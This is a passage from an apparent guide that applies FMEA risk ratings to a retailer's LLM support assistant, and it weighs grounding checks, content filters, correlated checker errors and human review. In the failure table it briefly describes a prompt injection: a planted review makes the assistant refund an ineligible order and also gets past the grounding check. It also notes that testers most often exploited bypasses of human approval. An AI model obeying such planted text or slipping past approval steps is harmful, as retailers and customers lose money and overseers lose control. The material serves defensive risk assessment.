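Any measure the retailer takes should lower the occurrence (O) rating on the worksheet if it prevents failures, or the detection (D) rating if it catches them before they do harm. It is harder to decide which rating content filters and grounding checks should lower. A grounding check automatically tests whether the supplied documents support each claim in an answer. It runs after the model has written the answer, so it can't prevent the model from writing a false one, but it can block that answer before the customer reads it.

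The car industry's rating tables give such controls no credit in the O or D column. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), from the German car industry's quality centre, presents a late draft of the joint American and German handbook. In that draft, O takes account of prevention, and D covers only tests done before a design goes into production or a product leaves the factory. Asking the assistant 1,000 test questions before a model update would count under D, but filtering its live replies would not. Filtering could count under D on the radiotherapy scale, where D is the chance that a failure goes unnoticed.

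### Monitoring and system response

The handbook covers live controls in a supplement called FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). It suits systems such as a brake controller that detects a faulty sensor and switches to a backup mode. A design without monitoring doesn't need an FMEA-MSR, according to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, has added the supplement to its own FMEA standard.

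FMEA-MSR keeps the severity rating but replaces occurrence (O) with frequency (F), which rates how often the cause arises in use, and detection (D) with monitoring (M). In VDA QMC's draft, M is 1 if the system always detects the fault and responds in time, whatever the operating conditions, and 10 if it can't detect the fault in time or at all.

The time limit is the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time a malfunction can last before it becomes hazardous if no safety mechanism acts. The first printing of the handbook named the wrong interval in this rule. The Japanese Standards Association's list of corrections, *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), gives M = 10 to any monitoring and response that misses the fault tolerant time interval.

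For the support assistant, this interval depends on the failure. Money from a wrongful refund may be gone within seconds, so a check has to finish before the refund call. A customer told she has 60 days to return her boots, when she has 30, loses nothing until day 31, so an overnight check that emails her a correction could still be in time. Accendo Reliability (2018) gives a simpler scale for failures in service, on which planned offline testing of this kind would rate a 6 or 7.

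The supplement also separates the effect of a fault from the milder effect that remains after the system responds. According to Ansys, which sells FMEA software, the team uses the severity of the milder effect when M is 1. No grounding check is reliable enough to be rated 1, so the false answer keeps its full severity.

Good monitoring doesn't make a frequent fault acceptable, either. In VDA QMC's draft, a fault with a severity of 10 and a frequency of 5 or more gets high priority even when the monitoring rating (M) is 1 or 2, because frequent warnings and workshop visits put the company's reputation at risk. Similarly, if an assistant fails in 3% of conversations, a perfect grounding check would still block an answer in that 3%.

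For the retailer, the credit might go as follows:

| Control | When it acts | Where to credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting last year's returns policy | Before the model answers | O |
| Content filter on incoming messages | Before the model reads the message | O, in rows that such messages cause |
| Test questions before a model update | Before release | D, in the car industry's sense |
| Grounding check on replies | After the model answers, before the customer reads | M, or D if the worksheet has no M |
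| Overnight check of the logs | After the customer has read the reply | M or D, if a correction can arrive before the harm |

### Crediting a check only once

Most worksheets for language-model applications have no M column, so the team has to credit a grounding check in either O or D. Suppose the retailer's 1,500 unsupported answers a month were counted before it had a grounding check, and a new check catches 80% of them. On the radiotherapy scales, a 3% failure rate has an O of 9. If customers rarely notice these failures, D is 10. With a severity of 4, the RPN is 360.

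If the team credits the check under D, 20% of failures still escape, which rates a 9, and the RPN falls to 324. If it credits the check under O, 0.6% of conversations still deliver an unsupported answer, which rates a 7, and the RPN falls to 280. Crediting it under both gives 252 but counts the same check twice. The D rating falls only from 10 to 9 because the radiotherapy scale gives a 10 to everything above 20%, so a check that misses 20% of failures barely qualifies for a 9.

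Whether to credit a check under O or D depends on how the team measured O. If staff sampled what the model wrote before any check, the credit belongs under D. If they sampled what customers received, the check has already lowered O and shouldn't lower D as well.

### One alarm in three

Like a model judge, a check has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate. It also has a coverage, which is the share of answers that it examines at all. If a check examines 90% of the conversations that contain failures and flags 89% of those, it catches 80% of all failures. (Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* uses "diagnostic coverage" for the share of a hardware part's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control, which corresponds to the 80%.)

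Coverage can be lower than a buyer expects. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the "Classic" tier of Amazon's check doesn't support conversational uses, which would rule it out for the retailer. Google Cloud's check skips claims that it classifies as needing no support.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% (also invented), the month looks like this:

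| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsupported answer | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Sound conversations | 2,425 | 46,075 | 48,500 |
| Total | 3,625 | 46,375 | 50,000 |

The check is right about 95% of sound conversations, but these so outnumber the conversations with false answers that only one alarm in three is real. If the check blocks whatever it flags, 2,425 customers a month won't receive a good answer. That failure needs its own row, "refuses a question that the policy answers", with an occurrence rating of 9. The retailer turns away about two customers for every false answer it stops, so blocking is worthwhile only if a false answer is more than twice as bad as a needless refusal.

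The alarms become less reliable as the assistant improves. If better retrieval cut the failures from 1,500 to 150, the check would raise 120 real alarms and about 2,490 false ones, so one alarm in 22 would be real. The team should recalculate the value of a check after any change that lowers O.

### How a grounding check works

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a typical grounding check. The application sends the check an answer and a set of facts, such as the retrieved policy passages. The check splits the answer into claims and looks for facts that support each one. A threshold between 0 and 1 sets how strong the support must be. Google Cloud's *使用 RAG 检查接地情况*, the Chinese edition of the guide, states that the default is 0.6 and that higher thresholds produce fewer but stronger citations.

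The check also returns a support score for the whole answer, which rises with the fraction of claims that the facts support, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference page. A team that blocks answers by this score alone could let a serious error through, because an answer with nine correct claims and one wrong deadline may still score around 0.9.

Amazon's grounding check blocks answers that score below a threshold, and AWS warns that raising the threshold blocks more answers. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the check can also report a problem without blocking anything. In FMEA-MSR terms, that is monitoring without a response, and it earns credit only if somebody acts on the report in time.

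Even a perfectly accurate grounding check misses some failures. If retrieval supplies last year's policy, an answer that repeats it passes, so *Context validation (grounding)*, a software vendor's help page, tells customers to keep the knowledge base current. An answer that omits something, such as the store-credit rule, also passes. If a supplied repair guide recommends the solvent glue, an answer that repeats the recommendation passes even when the customer has no window to open. The team should give the check no credit in any of these rows.

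### Measured accuracy of grounding checks

Published accuracy is moderate for the rows where a check can help. *HalluGuard* (2025) compares checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, averages 77.6% balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), and the specialised MiniCheck-7B averages 77.4%. Both score around 60% on one of the 11 datasets and around 90% on another. On the dataset closest to the retailer's case, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, they score 85.9% and 84.0%.

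The invented check has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, slightly better than either. A checker with the average score and the same sensitivity would have a false-alarm rate of about 25%, or 12,000 false alarms a month.

These scores are also per claim, and the retailer's conversations contain about 15 claims each. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of sound claims, and these errors were independent, it would flag 54% of sound conversations. To flag only 5% of sound conversations, it could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of sound claims. Real false alarms probably cluster in the same conversations, so fewer conversations would be flagged at a given error rate.

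A check's sensitivity varies with the kind of error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models notice corrupted legal citations. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the cited passage didn't support the point, they caught only 36.5–60.6% of the hardest examples in court opinions, often because they accepted an overlap in topic as support. Stronger instructions raised the catch rate but also caused more false alarms. The retailer's equivalent would be an answer that quotes the correct policy document but gives its 60-day limit for exchanges as the limit for returns. A check might catch 80% of failures overall but only half of this kind.

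Numerical claims are also a weak spot. *FinGround* (2026), a system that checks financial answers claim by claim, has an F1 score of 91.4% overall, 95.6% for claims about an entity's attributes and 88.1% for numerical claims (F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real). FinGround's tests also separate prevention from detection unusually well. Better retrieval improved the competing systems by 37–39%, which would be credited to O in a worksheet. With the same retrieval, FinGround's hallucination rate was a further 68–76% lower. When the researchers switched off the step that rewrites faulty answers, detection was just as good but accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so some of the credit that might otherwise go to the detector belongs to the rewriting step.

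A high score can also reflect the design of the test. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares hallucination detectors with a simple measure of text similarity and flags a possible artefact if a detector scores barely better than that measure. A retailer could run the same comparison on a vendor's check, using the retailer's own conversations.

### Measured accuracy of content filters

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks to a range of models acting as filters. Half the items were harmful. The table shows six of the models:

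| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 6% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |

The first three are almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini missed nearly three times as many harmful items as Qwen2.5-32B. Models built specifically as filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses.

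To choose between filters, Hu adds up the cost of their errors:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. If 1% of messages are harmful and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, OLMo has a lower weighted error than Qwen2.5-32B, even though it misses more than half of the harmful messages. Qwen2.5-32B has the lower weighted error once a miss counts as much as more than about 19 false alarms. A team that has rated the severity of the harmful reply can use that rating as a starting point for λ.

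Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items don't show how often a filter will flag ordinary traffic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% when given what the researchers call prototypical examples, and 55.1% when given contextual ones. At the higher rate, fewer than one in 20 of its flags can match a human one. Gemini 3.5's flag rate stayed below 6%.

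Newer filters can raise fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly flags 9.8% of harmless items, less than half the rate of a Qwen filter with almost the same F1 score. *ExpGuard* (2026), a filter for finance, health and law, catches 86.2% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both results come from the filters' developers. None of these catch rates should go into a prompt injection row without an adaptive test.

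### Adding a second control

The grounding check leaves the retailer with 300 unsupported answers a month. Suppose the team adds a second control that catches 60% of unsupported answers when tested alone. If the two controls miss failures independently, the second catches 180 of the 300 and leaves 120.

But the 300 failures that got past the first control may be harder to catch than typical ones. If the second control catches only 30% of them, 210 are left, and D on the radiotherapy scale would be 8 instead of 7. This is consistent with the second control catching 60% of all 1,500 failures, since it would catch 90 of the 300 that the first control missed and 810 of the 1,200 that the first control caught. The second control also adds false alarms. If each control wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, the two could together flag nearly 10%, or about 4,700 a month.

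*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) provides the mathematics for chains of checks with shared blind spots. Each faulty answer has its own chance, α, of passing a check. If every answer has the same α, the checks are independent. If α is 1 for some answers and 0 for the rest, further checks of the same kind achieve nothing. With ᾱ as the average of α and ρ as the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, both checks pass a faulty answer with probability:

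ᾱ² + ρ × ᾱ × (1 − ᾱ)

For copies of the retailer's check, ᾱ is 0.2. The table gives the unsupported answers left out of 1,500 (the middle figure in the last row assumes that α follows a beta distribution):

| Number of checks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 60 | 180 | 300 |
| 3 | 12 | 132 | 300 |

ρ is likely to be near the high end when a model checks its own answers. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when those errors came from an outside source.

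### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even if the second control is a different company's model, it may make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

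Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One Google model and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge marked shared wrong answers as correct and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

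This is only indirect evidence about grounding checks. A model answering an exam question relies on what it learned in training, while a grounding check is given the policy text. The study also measures which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

More recent studies differ on how often judges make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different, cheaper kind of judge, and combining the two kinds brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels, if the raters followed conventions that nobody had written down for the judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap between three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which shared 16.1%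 of errors on research tasks and 20.6% on coding.

If that overlap means shared errors divided by all the errors either model made, and the models err equally often, each repeats roughly 28–34% of another's errors. A second model would then correct about two-thirds of the first one's mistakes, more than the 60% in the retailer's optimistic case. The benefit evidently depends on the task and the models, so no single discount for shared errors suits every case.

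The team can measure the overlap by running both controls on the same known failures and counting how many of the first control's misses the second one catches. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. With 50 known failures, the first control would miss about 10, and if the second caught 3 of those, its true catch rate on such misses could be anywhere from 11% to 60%. With 500 known failures and 100 misses, the range around a 30% catch rate would narrow to 22% to 40%.

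A control that isn't a language model may share fewer of the grounding check's blind spots. For example, an ordinary program could compare each number of days stated in a reply with the deadline in the policy database. It would miss most other errors, but it wouldn't pass a claim just because a source covers the same topic. However, if the program and the grounding check both rely on last year's policy, they will pass the same wrong deadline.

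## Crediting human review as a control

The retailer could also have staff read the assistant's answers before customers do. Listing "staff review" in the controls column does not by itself justify a detection (D) score of 3, which on the radiotherapy scale means that reviewers miss one failure in 200. In experiments with planted errors, people have missed a far larger share.

Teams rely heavily on human review without measuring it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes human oversight as the component that researchers in that field propose most often and evaluate least.

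### What a low rating assumes

To stop a false answer, a reviewer has to read it, have the source at hand, have time to compare the two, know the subject and be able to halt the reply or refund. In this invented example, each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

| Condition | Chance | Share of errors still catchable |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft | 95% | 95% |
| Has the current policy at hand | 90% | 86% |
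| Has time to compare them | 80% | 68% |
| Knows enough to recognise the error | 90% | 62% |
| Can stop the reply in time | 95% | 58% |

None of the five chances looks alarming, but the reviewer misses 42% of errors, which rates a 10. (The calculation is slightly pessimistic, since a reviewer without the policy may still recognise some errors from memory.)

Court filings suggest that the first two conditions often fail. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. A person submitted each filing, although looking up the citations should have exposed the fabrication. Some filers had no lawyer, and Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. The count isn't a miss rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations people removed before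 filing.

Drafts can also take up reviewers' time. At a New York health system, software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the 75 professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts and that the unneeded ones added to their reading.

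Knowing the subject includes knowing what a complete answer contains. Staff at NYU Langone found no agreed definition of a good hospital-stay summary in the literature and spent weeks developing one before asking a model to write summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Without a definition, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a draft had left anything out.

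The last condition depends on timing, since an overnight review comes too late to stop a refund. In an agent workflow, a person may have to approve an action before the agent takes it. Microsoft reports in its June 2026 taxonomy that bypassing human approval was the weakness its testers exploited most consistently, and it advises companies to audit approval steps as security controls.

### Experiments with planted errors

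The most direct way to measure how well a reviewer catches errors is to plant some and count how many get through. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They detected 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They missed 45% of even the largest errors, which would give their review a D of 10. The experts were commenting on ratings rather than approving a document, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stopped an error they noticed.

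Training doesn't reliably protect reviewers from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other half, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

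The trial measured diagnostic quality, not the share of errors that physicians noticed. It also had no group working without the model, so some of the difference may have come from losing good advice rather than being influenced by bad advice. But bad advice can itself do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

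Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
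|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were categories for an image rather than generated text, and they did not come from a real AI system.

Teams often send a person only the answers the model is least sure about, but people may be most easily misled on these. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such items, 76 of which the model had answered incorrectly. When participants saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

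Reviewers can also miss errors without deferring to a machine. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted in a paper. Some reviewers may have noticed the flaw without mentioning it, but hiding from reviewers that a model wrote a draft wouldn't guarantee that they read it carefully.

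The evidence for programmers is less direct. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated generated code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. This gives reason to doubt that they read the code closely, but it doesn't show what share of defects they catch.

#### Evidence that people do resist wrong output

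Two medical studies are more encouraging. In breast screening, a second reader often checks the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

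*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians received help from a chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians working without it, which is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output. But a physician could write notes in the usual way and still accept one wrong dose from the chatbot, so the result doesn't justify a low detection (D) rating.

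The two studies show that people don't always approve what a model produces. How well reviewers detect errors depends on the task and on how the organisation sets up the review, so a team can't reuse another team's detection rating.

### Why catch rates may fall as the model improves

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of targets in the material annotators reviewed and found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of the studies, individual annotators missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the material. The retailer's unsupported answers are rarer still, appearing in only 3% of conversations.

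People may also trust an accurate model more. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 577 participants a diagram generator that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Participants who saw more errors used it less. A reviewer who rarely sees an error might therefore check less, although the experiment measured how much people used the tool, not how well they checked its output.

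The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In *EduPanel*, experts caught small errors less often than large ones. Fluent, confident wording could make errors even harder to spot, but *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. Each part of the argument therefore has some support, but none of these studies followed the same reviewers through a change of model.

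A better model can let fewer errors reach customers even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose staff review every answer and catch 70% of the retailer's 1,500 false ones, so 450 reach customers. A new model gives only 500 false answers, but the catch rate falls to 40%, so 300 reach customers. The catch rate would have to fall to 10% before as many errors reached customers as before. The danger is that a team that keeps the old 70% catch rate in its worksheet would expect only 150 errors to reach customers.

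### Review aids and limits on volume

A good review aid directs attention to the parts of a draft that need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit may come largely from the three models, so a team that already credits them as an automatic check shouldn't also credit the physicians with the same catches.

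Other aids can backfire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts meant to make people think before accepting AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. People missed errors most often with "what if" prompts and least often with prompts to examine the plan's assumptions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that showing the reasons for an AI decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases trust in wrong recommendations.

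An aid for lawyers could look up citations automatically. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search for evidence, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about four in ten of its flags were right, so a lawyer would still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an aid for reviewing summaries of legal depositions that shows the reviewer omissions as well as unsupported claims, which would suit the retailer's store-credit row.

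An aid that flags too much can overwhelm the people it is meant to help. The retailer's hypothetical grounding check flags 3,625 conversations a month. At four minutes each, reading them would take about 240 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If only one person is available, the retailer needs a daily limit on reviews and a rule for the overflow, such as holding a refund until somebody can read the request. If the retailer approved the overflow automatically, nobody would check it for errors.

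The choice of model also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

About a third of the retailer's flagged conversations contain a real failure, compared with 3% of all conversations, so failures are about 11 times as common in the reviewer's queue. If the annotation results carry over, the reviewer should miss a smaller share of failures in this queue than when reviewing all conversations.

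Adding reviewers catches more errors only under the right voting rule. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 57%, slightly more than one person alone. If any one of them can block an answer, they miss only 17%, but they also block more sound answers.

### Earning a detection rating with seeded errors

A team could try to measure how well review works by auditing the answers that staff approved, but the result depends on how strict the auditor is. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found at least one failure, verified by two AI models, in 31.3% of them. In a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied. If the team plants errors instead, it knows what reviewers should have found.

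*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) compares the review of AI agents with a test that medical laboratories already use, in which samples with known but undisclosed results are processed alongside real patient samples. It recommends measuring detection end to end, including gaps in automatic monitoring as well as human mistakes.

For the support assistant, the procedure could be as follows:

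1. Choose one row of the worksheet, such as "states an entitlement that the supplied policy does not contain", and set the D that the team hopes to earn.
2. Write errors of that kind based on real failures, with the same fluent wording and a realistic mix of obvious and subtle cases. Omissions need their own set.
3. Put them in copies of real drafts and mix these into the normal queue. Seeding 3% of drafts keeps errors fairly rare, while seeding half of them would flatter the reviewers.
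4. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when or where. The software should hold every seeded draft after the reviewer's decision, so that none reaches a customer or triggers a refund.
5. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected or blocked it in time. Record how many sound drafts they blocked as well.
6. Calculate the miss rate and its 95% range, and take D from the upper end.
7. Repeat the test after a change to the model, the staff, the review screen or the workload.

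With 100 seeded errors, the Wilson interval gives these ratings on the radiotherapy scale:

| Errors missed out of 100 | 95% range for the miss rate | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% | 6 |
| 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 8 |
| 12 | 7.0% to 19.8% | 9 |
| 30 | 21.9% to 39.6% | 10 |

Catching all 100 errors in a seeded test supports a detection rating of only 6. To justify the 3 that the team might have entered at the start, reviewers would have to catch about 765 seeded errors without missing any. At a seeding rate of 3%, even 100 errors require more than 3,300 drafts, so a small team may need several weeks to finish one row of the worksheet.

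If reviewers see only flagged conversations, the team should plant the errors before the grounding check. Suppose the check flags 80% of the planted errors and reviewers stop 70% of those. Together they stop 56%, so the end-to-end miss rate is 44% and D is 10. Testing only the reviewers would give a miss rate of 30%, because it would leave out the errors the check didn't flag.

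## Multiplying and ranking the ratings

The retailer's team can now use the rates for the failures and the controls to fill in its worksheet. All the figures below are invented. Severity (S) follows the scale used for the boots, on which 4 is a loss of up to $200 and 10 is a serious injury. Occurrence (O) and detection (D) follow the radiotherapy scales. O is based on failures per conversation before any check, so the controls affect D, not O.

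| | Unsupported policy answer | Injected refund | Harmful advice | Wrong refund amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | States an entitlement that no supplied document contains | Refunds an ineligible order when a retrieved review contains instructions | Recommends a restricted glue to a customer working in a closed room | Refunds the wrong sum when an order has several items |
| Cause | The model fills a gap in the policy with a plausible rule | An attacker planted the text, and the model obeys it | The developers' instructions omit the restricted list | The model copies another item's price |
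| Effect | The customer loses up to $200 | The retailer loses $120 | Fumes seriously injure the customer | The customer or the retailer loses up to $200 |
| Control | Grounding check, then a second automatic check | Grounding check | Content filter on replies | Program that compares the refund with the order record |
| S | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| O | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| RPN | 288 | 80 | 180 | 48 |

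The 1,500 unsupported answers a month are 3% of conversations, so O is 9. The two checks together miss 210 of them, or 14%, so D is 8. Injected refunds and harmful advice each arise about 10 times a month (0.02%). The grounding check doesn't count as detection for the injected refund, because the planted review is one of the documents it accepts as support. A customer who profits from the error won't report it either. The filter on replies misses 20% of the harmful advice. Wrong amounts arise 25 times a month, and the program misses 1% of them. The team could establish that figure by running the program on thousands of old orders.

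All rows in a ranking need the same denominator, although refund calls are a better one for judging the refund tool alone. If the assistant makes 4,000 refund calls a month, the injected refund would have an O of 6 per call and an RPN of 240. It would then rank above the harmful advice, even though the number of injected refunds had not changed.

### Why the product has no defined meaning

Ratings from 1 to 10 only indicate order. An effect rated 10 is worse than one rated 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. Bowles raised this objection in a 2003 paper, and a journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

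*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) shows that only 120 different products are possible, so 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. The four highest values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. An RPN of 120 can come from 24 different combinations of ratings. The RPN therefore looks much finer-grained than the three coarse judgements behind it, an effect that *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance* describes as a fictitious increase in resolution.

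The team can compare two rows by ranks alone if one is at least as bad as the other on all three scales. This puts the unsupported answer above the wrong refund amount. In each of the other five pairs, each row is worse on at least one scale, so the team has to decide how much a point on one scale is worth on another.

The objection is weaker for O and D than for S, because O and D stand for percentages on the radiotherapy scales. But then the team should multiply the percentages, not the ratings. Unsupported answers reach 3% × 14% = 0.42% of conversations, or 210 a month, and harmful advice reaches 0.02% × 20% = 0.004%, or 2 a month, so unsupported answers are 105 times as common. Multiplying the ratings gives 9 × 8 = 72 and 2 × 9 = 18, a ratio of only 4.

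The gap shrinks because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Three points on most of the occurrence scale correspond to a tenfold change in frequency. Multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms, so adding the ratings would come closer to the real product. The unsupported answer and the harmful advice both add up to 21. If a point of severity is worth about as much as a point of occurrence, the tie equates one serious injury with about 100 losses of up to $200. Few people would agree to that exchange if asked directly, but a team accepts it by adding its ratings. Multiplying the ratings also implies an exchange, though a less visible one.

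### How a two-point change reverses the order

In the worksheet, the unsupported answer (RPN 288) ranks well above the harmful advice (RPN 180). If there were 50 cases of harmful advice a month instead of 10, its O would be 4 instead of 2. Its RPN would then be 10 × 4 × 9 = 360, and it would rank above the unsupported answer.

The team probably can't tell those two rates apart, so the order of the two most urgent rows depends on a guess. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain no harmful advice 92% of the time at the lower rate and 67% of the time at the higher one. Staff would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a case to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

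Changing a rating by one point changes the RPN by the product of the other two ratings. For the harmful advice, one point of occurrence changes the RPN by 90 and one point of severity by only 18, so the team's least certain rating has the largest effect. For the unsupported answer, one point of severity changes the RPN by 72, and the severity rating is debatable too. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a manufacturing scale, rates a failure 4 to 6 if it annoys a customer and 7 or 8 if it leaves a customer highly dissatisfied. A team using it might rate the loss of $120 as 7, which would raise the RPN from 288 to 504.

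### When most rows reach the top of the scale

The radiotherapy scales give O = 10 to every failure rate above 5% and D = 10 to every miss rate above 20%. Rates this high are alarming in a clinic but common in generated text, as the orthodontic stress test and the experiments with planted errors showed.

Suppose the retailer splits the unsupported answers by topic and counts failures per conversation on that topic. Questions about refunds fail 6% of the time and questions about items the policy doesn't mention fail 16% of the time, but both get an occurrence rating of 10. If the controls on both miss more than 20% of failures, D is also 10. Every such row then has an RPN of 100 × S, so the RPN ranks these rows by severity alone.

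The RPN can also fail to reflect improvements. Suppose the team cuts the failure rate on unlisted items from 16% to 6% and the share of failures that the controls miss from 60% to 30%. Wrong answers then reach 1.8% of these customers instead of 9.6%, but the RPN stays at 400.

The ratings are still of some use because they separate rare failures, such as the injected refund, from common ones. A team could also write its own occurrence scale. If 1 meant 0.01%, 10 meant 50%, and each point multiplied the frequency by about 2.6, then rates of 3%, 6% and 16% would score about 7, 8 and 9. The team could no longer compare its ratings with worksheets on the old scale, but that comparison was of little use.

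### The action-priority table

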